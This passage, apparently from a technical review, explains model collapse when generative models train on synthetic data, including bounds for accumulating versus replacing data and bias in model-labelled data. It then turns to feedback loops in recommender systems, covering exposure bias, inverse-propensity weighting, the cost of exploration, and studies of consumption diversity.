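In that experiment without real data, each generation's output replaced the previous training set. Developers could instead keep the old data and add the new, or collect fresh real data each time. Estimating a mean shows how much this matters. Let $e_t$ be the error of the estimate at generation $t$, and $u_t$ the sampling error in a batch of $n$ new examples. With replacement, the new batch is centred on the previous estimate, so $e_t = e_{t-1} + u_t$ and the errors add up. With accumulation, the new batch is only one of $t$ batches, and the others already average to the previous estimate:

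$$e_t = \frac{(t-1)\,e_{t-1} + (e_{t-1} + u_t)}{t} = e_{t-1} + \frac{u_t}{t}$$

If each batch has a sampling variance of $\sigma^2/n$, the expected squared error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\, t \ \text{ with replacement}, \qquad \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\frac{1}{i^2} \le \frac{\pi^2}{6}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n} \ \text{ with accumulation}$$

The factor $\pi^2/6$ is about 1.64. The next table applies the same reasoning to other ways of choosing the training data. Its errors are for large $n$ and are scaled so that the error is 1 at generation 1, when the learner has $n$ real examples.

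| Training data at generation $t$ | Squared error, $t = 10$ | Squared error, $t = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic batch only | 10 | 100 |
| $t$ batches, all from the latest model | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Latest batch only, 10% of it real | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| All batches so far, only the first one real | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| A random $n$ examples from those batches | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| All batches so far, 10% of each new one real | 1.12 | 0.78 |
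| All batches so far, half of each new one real | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| All batches so far, all real | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Accumulation without new real data stops the error from growing, but the result is still worse than using the first batch alone, which would give an error of 1 rather than 1.63. The synthetic examples add noise but no new information about the real mean, so the learner needs new real data to improve on its first estimate.

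Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved the $\pi^2/6$ bound for linear regression. With $d$ input features, $T$ examples per generation and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the excess squared error on real data is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T - d - 1} \times \left(t \ \text{ with replacement}, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{t}\frac{1}{i^2} \ \text{ with accumulation}\right)$$

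The theorem assumes that the true relation is linear, that the features are uncorrelated with equal variance, that every generation reuses the same inputs, and that $T \ge d + 2$.

In *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, Dey and Donoho (2024) extend the result to a large family of statistical models, including logistic regression. They also assume that the real data fit the model family and that the inputs come from a known, unchanging distribution. Their result holds in the limit of large samples with the number of generations fixed, so it does not capture slow effects such as the Gaussian's shrinking variance, which becomes serious only after about $n$ generations.

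Neural networks meet few of these conditions, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The loss on test stories rose with every generation under replacement, but stayed level or fell under accumulation. Because accumulation also increases the amount of training data, they tried replacement with equally large synthetic sets. The models still got worse, though more slowly, which matches the second row of the table. The "real" stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment shows that a chain can preserve its starting distribution even when that distribution is itself model output.

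Accumulation worked less well for pictures of faces. A chain of VAEs trained with replacement eventually produced nearly the same face every time. With accumulation, the faces still varied in major features such as gender but lost details such as glasses, and the test error still rose slowly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which a different image model, trained on a much smaller dataset, deteriorated quickly even with accumulation.

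### Is collapse a serious risk?

Part of this dispute is about definitions. Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 papers and found eight meanings of "model collapse", including any rise in average risk, a rise without limit, vanishing variance, the loss of rare data, and a change in how fast the error falls as data are added. In one earlier study, a standard measure of the error in generated faces doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The study called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising.

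The fourth row of the table can be read in the same two ways. After 100 generations, the error is 1.63 times the first model's and will never exceed 1.65 times. But someone who expects more data to bring better models would call that a disaster, because 100 batches of real data would have given an error 163 times smaller, or 0.01 times the first model's.

The case for serious risk rests on this second comparison. *Strong model collapse* (2024), as Schaeffer and colleagues describe it, argues that mixing in real data generally doesn't help unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Even a small synthetic share can matter. Suppose 1% of the training data come from a generator whose mean is off by half a standard deviation. The learner's estimate of the mean then has a bias of 0.005 standard deviations, however much data it has. Sampling error is larger than this bias up to about 40,000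 examples. Beyond that, the synthetic 1% is the main source of error, and adding more data in the same proportions barely helps. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that several studies found larger datasets and models can amplify collapse, and this bias may be part of the reason.

That calculation assumes that the generator never improves. In the sixth and seventh rows of the table, every new batch also contains synthetic data, yet the error keeps falling because each generator is trained on the real data that arrived before it. The practical disagreement is therefore partly about whether synthetic data on the internet will improve as models do.

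Schaeffer and colleagues expect developers to keep old data as they add new data. They argue that the most alarming experiments are unrealistic because developers don't discard existing data after training a model. Developers have been adding data, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama model to 15 trillion for Llama 3, and filtering it better. Schaeffer and colleagues predict no catastrophic or unlimited rise in average risk, but they expect models to lose some rare data.

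They also calculate how long total collapse would take in a model where each generation redraws $D$ items from the previous one until only one kind is left. Their estimate is proportional to $D$ times the entropy of the original distribution. That can't be right for very diverse data, because after about $2D$ generations on average, all the items are copies of a single original item. Total collapse may still be trillions of generations away, since $D$ would be about a quadrillion tokens. However, an item that occurs only once has about a 37% chance of disappearing in the next generation, however large $D$ is, so the rarest facts start to be lost long before total collapse.

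Almost all the evidence that accumulation works is about average risk, which can stay nearly constant while rare cases disappear. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that, to their knowledge, nobody has worked out how accumulation affects the other kinds of collapse. Schaeffer also co-wrote the main accumulation study, so the two papers are not independent. Developers may also be unable to afford to train on everything they have accumulated. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) think it most realistic that developers train on a sample of it, and point out that successive versions of GPT and of Microsoft's Phi models reused some of the same datasets. Sampling raises the limit on the error from 1.64 to about 2.9 for the mean, but the limit for neural networks is unknown.

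### When only the labels are synthetic

In Taori and Hashimoto's image tagger, each round adds $m$ photographs with human labels and $k$ with labels from the current model. Suppose that training adds at most $\delta$ to whatever bias is already in the data, where the bias might be the share of health workers tagged "nurse" minus the true share. If the bias in the data settles at $B$, the model's bias is at most $B + \delta$. The model labels a fraction $k/(m+k)$ of the new data, so in the worst case

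$$B = \frac{k}{m+k}(B + \delta), \qquad \text{which gives} \quad B = \frac{k}{m}\,\delta \quad \text{and} \quad B + \delta = \frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

Taori and Hashimoto prove that the model's bias stays within this last quantity in every round. The limit is $2\delta$ if half of the new labels come from the model and $5\delta$ if 80% do, and there is no limit without new human labels.

The tagger that labels every ambiguous photograph "nurse" raises the share from 67% to 100%, so its $\delta$ is at least 0.33 and the bound does not rule out any increase. The tagger that picks "nurse" at random two thirds of the time has $\delta = 0$. More generally, if a model has learned the label probabilities to within a TV distance of $\delta$ and samples its labels from them, it adds at most $\delta$ to any bias measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

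They tested the bound in three experiments:

- **Image classification.** Half of the images showed dogs. After about 90 rounds with 80% of the new labels from the model, the share of images it classified as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. With 50%, it had risen by 0.3 points. Accuracy also improved, by 1.6 and 2.4 points, because the training set had grown tenfold.
- **Describing people in photographs.** For activities where 70% of the people were women, the first model already said "female" 90% of the time, so $\delta$ was about 20 points and the bound allowed anything up to 100%. After 16 rounds, the share was 97% with 80% of labels from the model and 95% with half. For activities with more men, the bias grew in the other direction.
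- **Completing sentences.** GPT-2 continued prompts from a dataset of toxic text, and 80% of the new examples were its own continuations. With a sampling method, the average number of quotation marks per continuation, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6. With beam search it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, while human continuations had 0.1.

If $\delta$ is estimated from the first model, the bound is about 4.7 quotation marks after 12 rounds, and the beam-search result exceeded it. That estimate can be too low, because the theorem requires a $\delta$ that holds for every dataset that might arise later, and beam search can exaggerate a pattern more once the pattern has become common.

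Training the beam-search model for five times as long, until it had nearly memorised its training set, reduced the final number of quotation marks to 0.8. An overfitted model tends to reproduce the proportions in its data, as a sampler does. But its text was less coherent, and the share copied from its training data rose from 11% to 25%.

These results assume that the kinds of input never change and that the fraction of labels produced by models stays constant. If that fraction keeps rising, the limit rises too.

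### Limits of ordinary training on mixed data

*Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) studies *empirical risk minimization*, the usual method, which chooses the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. The paper assumes the learner can't tell which examples are synthetic.

They derive the exact error of estimating a mean from accumulated data, for any synthetic share $\alpha$ of the new data. If $\alpha$ is below one half, the error falls in proportion to $1/t$ as the number of generations $t$ grows, as it would with only real data. Above one half, it falls as $t^{-2(1-\alpha)}$, so at 90% synthetic data, halving the error takes 32 times as many generations. At one half, the exact formula contains a logarithm that their simplified bounds leave out. Giving the first, fully real batch more weight reduces the error when $\alpha$ is close to 1.

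Classification can be worse, because the error may stop falling. Suppose the first model mislabels some region of inputs. In later rounds, a fraction $\alpha$ of the new labels there come from the model and are wrong, and the rest are right. If $\alpha$ is above one half, the wrong labels eventually outnumber the right ones, and a learner that minimises errors on the training data will keep the mistake. Amin and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the task is only to find a cutoff on a line and a perfect cutoff exists.

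Other learning methods can avoid this. In this noise-free setting, any label that disagrees with the previous model's prediction must be real, so a learner that keeps its earlier models can use those disagreements. Amin and colleagues construct algorithms whose error goes to zero however large the share of synthetic labels is, as long as some new labels are real. The algorithms work for any class of classifiers with a finite VC dimension, but the analysis places no limit on computation, so they show what is possible and are not ready for use.

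### Many models that learn from one another

The internet contains text from many models. According to Vu and colleagues, up to 40% of the content on some popular sites, such as Quora, is now AI-generated. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents models that train on each other's output as a graph, with an arrow from one model to another if the second trains on the first one's output. In every round, each model trains on new data from the sources that point to it. A source is stable if it never changes. Examples include a supply of real data and a model that was trained once on real data and never retrained.

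One of their examples has six models, here named A to F. A and B are stable. C learns from A and B, and F learns from C. D learns only from its own output, and E learns from B and D.

D collapses because it has no stable source. E collapses too, even if half of its data comes from B. If E weights the data from B and D equally when estimating a mean, its squared error includes a quarter of D's, which grows in every generation. C and F are safe, even though F never receives data directly from a stable source. If D also learned from B, all six would be safe. In general, a model collapses if it learns, directly or through other models, from any model that receives no data from a stable source, even indirectly.

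The rule is exact for linear regression, and it holds in the large-sample limit for many other methods that minimise an average loss. It covers only models that discard their old training data. The rule predicts whether a model collapses, meaning that its risk is much higher than the same amount of real data would give. A model that avoids collapse can still be noticeably worse than one trained on real data.

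Learning from other models can even help a model. In Vu and colleagues' analysis, each developer has some private data, and its model's output passes on part of what the model learned from that data. A model that had no examples of some topic can then learn about it from its competitors, but the models also become more alike. The theory is for linear regression, though they report both effects in experiments with language models too.

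### Diffusion models

At each step, a diffusion model uses an estimate of the *score*, the direction in which the image becomes more probable. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, analyse a chain in which a share $a$ of each generation's training data is fresh and real and the rest comes from the latest model. If $\varepsilon_k^2$ measures the error in the score at generation $k$, then after $N$ generations the chi-squared divergence from the real data is, up to constant factors and a bias term,

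$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}(1-a)^{2(N-1-k)}\,\varepsilon_k^2$$

Fresh data reduce the effect of errors from earlier generations. With 10% fresh data, an error shrinks to 12% of its original size after ten generations. With 50%, it shrinks to about a millionth. If every generation adds the same error, the total levels off at 5.3 times that error with 10% fresh data and 1.3 times with 50%. The mean in the third row of the table also has a limit of 5.3, because the errors follow the same recursion.

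The paper also proves a lower bound on the divergence, so the divergence can't go to zero unless the score errors do. The results apply when the score errors are small in nearly every generation. The number of samples needed to guarantee this can grow exponentially with the dimension, although real images may need fewer because they vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels.

Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, find that a chain drifts even if every model learns its score perfectly. In practice, the generation process stops slightly early, because the score becomes unstable close to the final image. A little noise therefore remains in every output, and the next generation learns it as part of the data. With early stopping at time $t_0$, the chain converges to

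$$p_\infty = a\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(1-a)^k\, \mathcal{U}_{(k+1)t_0}(p_{\text{data}})$$

where $\mathcal{U}_s$ shrinks the data slightly towards zero and adds Gaussian noise, more of both as $s$ increases. An average output has gone through this blurring $1/a$ times, or ten times with 10% fresh data. The blurring removes fine structure much faster than broad features such as the mean. Developers can prevent the drift from building up by bringing the stopping time closer to zero with each generation.

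### What follows for a downstream learner

Some of these theorems cover only one quantity, such as the error of a regression or the bias of a tagger, and imply nothing about a different learner that uses the same data. Bounds on a divergence are more general. Dey and Donoho bound the expected KL divergence between the real distribution and the model's, again by $\pi^2/6$ times its initial value with accumulation and $t$ times with replacement. If the first model's KL divergence is 0.02, then by Pinsker's inequality the expected TV distance is at most 0.10 at first, at most 0.13 in any later generation with accumulation, and at most 0.32 after ten generations of replacement. By the TV risk bound, a fixed classifier's expected error rate can differ between real and generated data by at most these same amounts. For a learner that trains on the generated data and is then used on real data, the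 limits on the excess error are twice as large, as in Kua and Song's bound for mixed training data.

The chi-squared bound for diffusion models also limits TV, which is at most half the square root of the chi-squared divergence. Going from 10% to 50% fresh data therefore roughly halves the limit on the risk drift, if the score errors and constants stay the same. The result on early stopping uses $W_2$, which is never smaller than $W_1$, so it limits the risk drift to $L \cdot W_2$ for a loss with Lipschitz constant $L$. By itself, it does not bound the error rate of a classifier with a sharp boundary.

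A downstream learner can also lose access to information before training begins. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studies analyses that first select a few promising variables from thousands and then fit a model to them. The experiment used a dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 gene-expression measurements, and each generation's model supplied the labels for the next. Over the generations, three selection methods chose variables that differed more and more from those they chose with real labels. Predictions got worse even when the final model was refitted to real labels, because refitting cannot recover a discarded variable. Accumulating data can prevent this, but only if the relevant variables still rank above the irrelevant ones in the combined data.

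TV bounds give little protection to small groups. If a group makes up 1% of the real data and disappears from the generator's output, while everything else keeps its proportions, the TV distance is only 0.01. A learner trained on that output could misclassify every member of the group, and its overall error rate would rise by at most one percentage point.

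## What happens when a recommender learns from clicks on its own recommendations?

A model can also keep a group out of the training data entirely. This happens routinely with recommenders, which choose the films, songs or products each user sees. People can click only on what they see, so the click log depends on both the deployed recommender and its users, which together are the generator. The learner is the next recommender, which engineers train on that log and deploy to replace the current one.

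As in performative prediction, the data depend on the deployed model. This is true even if the recommender doesn't influence anyone's tastes, because it determines which tastes users get a chance to express.

### Two equally good videos

Suppose two videos, A and B, are equally appealing, and 10% of the people who see either one click on it. On the first day, a platform happens to show A 800 times and B 200 times, so A gets about 80 clicks and B about 20. If the next recommender divides its displays in proportion to total clicks, it keeps showing A about 800 times a day and B about 200. After ten days, A has about 800 clicks and B about 200, so the gap has grown from 60 to 600. If the recommender instead shows only the video with more clicks, A has about 980 clicks after ten days and B still has about 20. In both cases, B looks less appealing in the log because users had fewer chances to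 choose it, which is called *exposure bias*.

Dividing clicks by displays would solve the problem here, since both videos have a click rate of 10%, but it doesn't help once the recommender has stopped showing an item. Suppose the platform shows B only 20 times. The probability that nobody clicks is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. If that happens, B's estimated click rate is zero, and a recommender that always picks the highest estimate will never show B again. Another million displays of A would make A's estimate more precise but leave B's at zero.

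No training method can recover the missing information from such a log alone. If the platform has never shown B, the log looks the same whether 1% or 50% of users would click on B. A model could guess B's appeal from similar videos, but only by assuming that users would respond to B as they do to those videos.

Holding back part of the log as a test set doesn't reveal the error either, because such a test favours recommenders similar to the one in use when users produced the log (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017, *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*).

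### Weighting the log

If every item had some chance of appearing, one can correct the log by giving more weight to the responses that were least likely to be in it. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, apply this method, *inverse-propensity weighting*, to recommenders. The *propensity* $P_{ui}$ is the probability that the log contains user $u$'s response to item $i$. With $U$ users and $I$ items, the estimated risk is

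$$\hat R = \frac{1}{UI}\sum_{(u,i)\,\in\,\text{log}} \frac{\ell_{ui}}{P_{ui}}$$

where $\ell_{ui}$ is the loss on that pair. A pair with a propensity of 0.05 appears in one log out of 20 but then counts 20 times, so on average it contributes exactly its own loss. The expected value of the estimate is therefore the true risk over all pairs.

For example, suppose a model predicts how many stars users would give to films, and users mostly rate films they like.

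| Kind of film | User–film pairs | Propensity | Ratings in the log | Weight | Model's error in stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User would like it | 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 2 | 0.2 |
| User would dislike it | 800 | 0.05 | 40 | 20 | 1.5 |

The model's true average error is 1.24 stars. The plain average over the 140 logged ratings is only 0.57, because the log is missing most of the films whose ratings the model predicts badly. The weighted estimate is (100 × 2 × 0.2 + 40 × 20 × 1.5) / 1,000 = 1.24.

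The method fails for any pair with a propensity of zero, because no weight can recover a response that is never observed. A recommender that always shows the 20 highest-scoring items creates many such pairs, unless users find the other items another way.

Small propensities also make the estimate unstable. In the example, the number of disliked films in the log typically varies by about 6 around its mean of 40. Each one adds 0.03 to the estimate, so the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.18 stars. If users rated only 0.5% of the films they disliked, the standard deviation would be about 0.6. Dividing by the total weight in the log, instead of by the number of pairs, gives the *self-normalized* estimate, which usually varies less but has a small bias. If the log happened to contain 46 disliked films, the ordinary estimate would be 1.42 and the self-normalized estimate 1.27.

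The propensities also have to be right. If engineers believed that users rate 10% of the films they dislike, the estimate would fall to 0.64, almost as bad as the plain average. A platform that chooses items with known probabilities can calculate the propensities of its displays, but when users decide what to watch or rate, engineers have to estimate the propensities. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) described the evaluation of such estimates for exposure bias as an open problem.

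Schnabel and colleagues tested the method on two datasets in which people had also rated randomly chosen items. Weighting lowered the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99 on Yahoo's song ratings, but only from 1.20 to 1.09 on ratings of coats by 290 people. The larger gain required about 2,700 ratings that the unweighted method did not have. The team used these, which were 5% of the ratings of randomly chosen songs, to estimate the propensities for songs.

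### What exploration costs

*Exploration* fills the gaps in the log directly. The platform sometimes shows items that its recommender would not have picked and records how users respond. If the platform makes a million displays a day, and users click on 10% of its best picks but only 2% of random items, using random items for 5% of displays loses 4,000 clicks a day, or 4% of what it would get by showing only its best picks. With 10,000 items, each gets five random displays a day. After 20 days each has had 100, usually enough to tell a click rate of 10% from one of 2%. With a billion items, the average wait for one random display would be about 55 years.

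Large platforms therefore have to explore selectively. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, using a Google short-video platform with billions of users. An ordinary experiment tends to show the harm from exploration and miss its benefit, because the models for both groups of users learn from the same log. Su and colleagues therefore kept a separate log for each group. The system added random variation to its scores for one group, with more variation where the model was less certain, and did not explore for the other. They trained one model on each log and compared the two models in a system without exploration. The model trained on the exploratory log led to higher user satisfaction, and its advantage grew over three months. Since the systems were otherwise the same, this is good evidence that exploration produced more useful data.

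In another experiment, they split the videos as well as the users, so each group had its own collection. In three months, reserving places for new and little-seen videos led to a 48% increase in the number that went on to receive over 10,000 positive responses. These responses came after a video had left the exploration programme, so the reserved places did not produce them directly. The difference in early successes widened over time, which Su and colleagues attribute to creators making more videos that did well. This makes creators part of the data generator.

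Su and colleagues also hid a random share of the videos from some users. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over four weeks. They suggest that a larger choice of videos would have the opposite effect. But hiding videos at random removes some popular ones too, so this test can't show how much users would gain from adding more obscure ones.

### Early simulations

Few researchers can run experiments on a large platform, so many simulate one. Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users with fixed tastes and measured how much similar users' choices overlapped. When a recommender was trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above the level that ideal recommendations would produce, then returned to it. When recommenders were retrained at every step, all except a random one raised the overlap above that level, without a matching gain in how much users liked their choices.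 Weighting the logged data reduced the overlap and made users better off in a preliminary test.

The comparison was imperfect because the single training run came after 50 steps of data collection, while repeated training began after 10. The simulated users also gave the second item on a list only 57% as much weight as the first, so a change in the recommender's ranking could easily change what they chose.

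*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) also lets tastes change. In its model, clicking an item can strengthen a user's interest in it, and ignoring the item can weaken that interest. The paper simulated five recommenders, each showing five items at a time from a pool of 100. All except the random one soon narrowed to about five items. Adding a little noise to a recommender that knew the user's interests exactly made those interests more extreme even faster, because the recommender found, by chance, items whose appeal grew quickly. More noise slowed the process. A steadily growing pool of items could stop it, but only if the recommender explored enough.

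The two simulations therefore model different problems. If users' tastes are fixed, exposure bias distorts the log, and weighting can in principle correct it. But if recommendations change those tastes, the result is a concept shift, and even a perfectly weighted log reflects what users liked under the old recommender. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a platform can't observe users' interests directly, which makes their model hard to check.

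### More variety for each person, less overall

Recommendations can broaden what each person consumes while concentrating total demand. Suppose ten readers each buy ten books a year, all from their own favourite genre, and no two share a favourite. Following a recommender's suggestions, each reader then replaces five of those books with crime novels, which none of them had bought before. Every reader now buys two genres instead of one, but crime accounts for half of all sales, whereas no genre previously had more than a tenth.

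Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues looked for this pattern in simulations based on the purchases of 2,191 Amazon customers (*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, 2025). Their follow-up, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (2026), used data from 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 listeners on the music service Last.fm. The items were product categories, such as coffee or vitamins, in the Amazon data and musical artists in the Last.fm data.

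Both sets of simulations started from six months of real data and ran for 24 simulated months, with the recommender retrained every month. Each user made as many choices on each day as in the real data. The *adoption rate* is the probability that a choice came from the recommender's list of 20 items. Otherwise the user picked from a set in which 40% of the items were generally popular, 40% came from the user's history and 20% were new to the user. The 2025 simulations compared seven recommenders, from a list of bestsellers to neural networks. The 2026 simulations compared eight, including a method based on item similarity (ItemKNN), matrix factorization (BPR), several neural networks that represent users and items as a graph, and two models that also used information such as age or product category.

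The main measure was the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when consumption is spread equally over items and approaches 1 when one item out of many receives all of it. The table shows the results as the adoption rate rose from 0 to 1.

| Measure after 24 months | Purchases (2025) | Purchases (2026) | Music (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Gini for each user | Fell by 11% to 35% | Changed little | Fell sharply |
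| Gini for all users together | Rose for most recommenders, by up to 28% | Rose for most, from 0.71 to 0.95 in one case | Changed little |
| Overlap between users | From 33% lower to 110% higher | More than doubled for three recommenders | At most 15% higher |

Purchases in the 2025 simulations show the pattern from the book example most clearly. With the graph-based recommender LightGCN and full adoption, nearly all new purchases went to the 20 most popular categories. But a recommender can be accurate without concentrating demand. NeuMF, a neural network and the most accurate of the seven recommenders, made each person's purchases more even without making total demand more concentrated.

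In the 2026 simulations of purchases, SpectralCF, BPR and DCN-V2 concentrated demand most. In the initial accuracy test, before the feedback loop began, their recommendations covered 2%, 7% and 4% of all categories, while the other five recommenders covered between 39% and 71%. Much of the concentration may therefore come from these three recommenders' narrow lists, whether or not they are repeatedly retrained.

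In the music results, a lower individual Gini does not always mean that people discovered new artists. With SpectralCF, the number of listeners per artist hardly changed, and people mostly spread their listening more evenly over artists they already knew.

### Does individual diversity fall over time?

Monthly measurements in the 2026 simulations show that the average individual Gini rose over time at every adoption rate, so individual consumption became less even. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity is illusory.

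That conclusion goes too far, because the Gini also rose at an adoption rate of zero, where nobody followed any recommendations. Something other than the recommender must have contributed. Isolating the recommender's effect requires comparing adoption rates after the same number of months. By that comparison, recommendations made individual music listening more even.

One likely cause of the rise is how the simulated users chose for themselves, since most of their options were already popular or familiar. The measure may be another, because it counts only items that a user has already consumed. Someone who buys coffee ten times and nothing else has a Gini of 0. Buying tea once raises it to 0.41, although the person has just tried something new. If the calculation uses each user's whole history, the Gini can rise even when tastes stay the same. Someone who chooses coffee with probability 0.8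 and tea with probability 0.2 has a Gini of 0 after one purchase and about 0.3 after many.

### Evidence from real platforms

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analysed a randomized field experiment, which doesn't require assumptions about how users choose. The experiment covered 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products at a large North American retailer. "Customers who bought this also bought" recommendations made total sales more concentrated than they were without recommendations. Recommendations based on what other customers had viewed had a smaller effect. Individual users sometimes bought a wider variety of products even as total sales became more concentrated, because similar users tried the same new products.

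Sales of niche products rose, but their market share fell because sales of popular products grew faster. For example, if niche sales rise from 100 to 110 while popular ones rise from 900 to 1,080, the niche share falls from 10% to 9.2%. The simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues could not have produced this result because they fixed the number of purchases in advance, so any gain for one category had to be a loss for another. An acknowledged limitation of the 2025 paper is that its simulated users ignore prices and have no brand loyalty.

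Holtz's *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* reports a field experiment on Spotify in which personalized recommendations changed the diversity of what people listened to and also affected listening in parts of the app outside the experiment. Barlacchi and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that recommendations narrow individual listening, while a study by Netflix researchers cites it to show that personalization spreads total consumption over more items. If both are right, this is the reverse of the pattern in the book example.

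*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compared a frozen version of Netflix's recommender with the version that engineers kept improving, using 8.5 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. The improvements increased total viewing and shifted viewing from the most popular titles towards moderately popular ones, with little effect on the most obscure.

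Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which a recommender falls back on popular titles when it has too little evidence about a user's interest in others. A better algorithm needs less evidence. The gain is small for the most popular titles, which already reach the right people, and for obscure ones, which have few viewings to learn from and few potential fans. It is larger for moderately popular titles, which have enough of both. An earlier Netflix paper, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), estimated that replacing Netflix's recommender with matrix factorization would reduce viewing by 4% and make it less diverse, while replacing it with a popularity ranking would reduce viewing by 12%. Netflix did not make either change, so the estimates come from a statistical model of users' choices.

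The retail and Netflix results are compatible because the studies compared different things. Lee and Hosanagar compared simple recommendations with none, while Aridor and colleagues compared an advanced recommender with a slightly better one. Neither comparison isolates the effect of repeated retraining. At Netflix, the updated recommender had better algorithms as well as newer data, and in ordinary experiments both groups' models usually learn from the same log. To measure how much a recommender concentrates demand by learning from its own log, a platform would have to train each group's recommender only on that group's data, as Su and colleagues did to measure the value of exploration.
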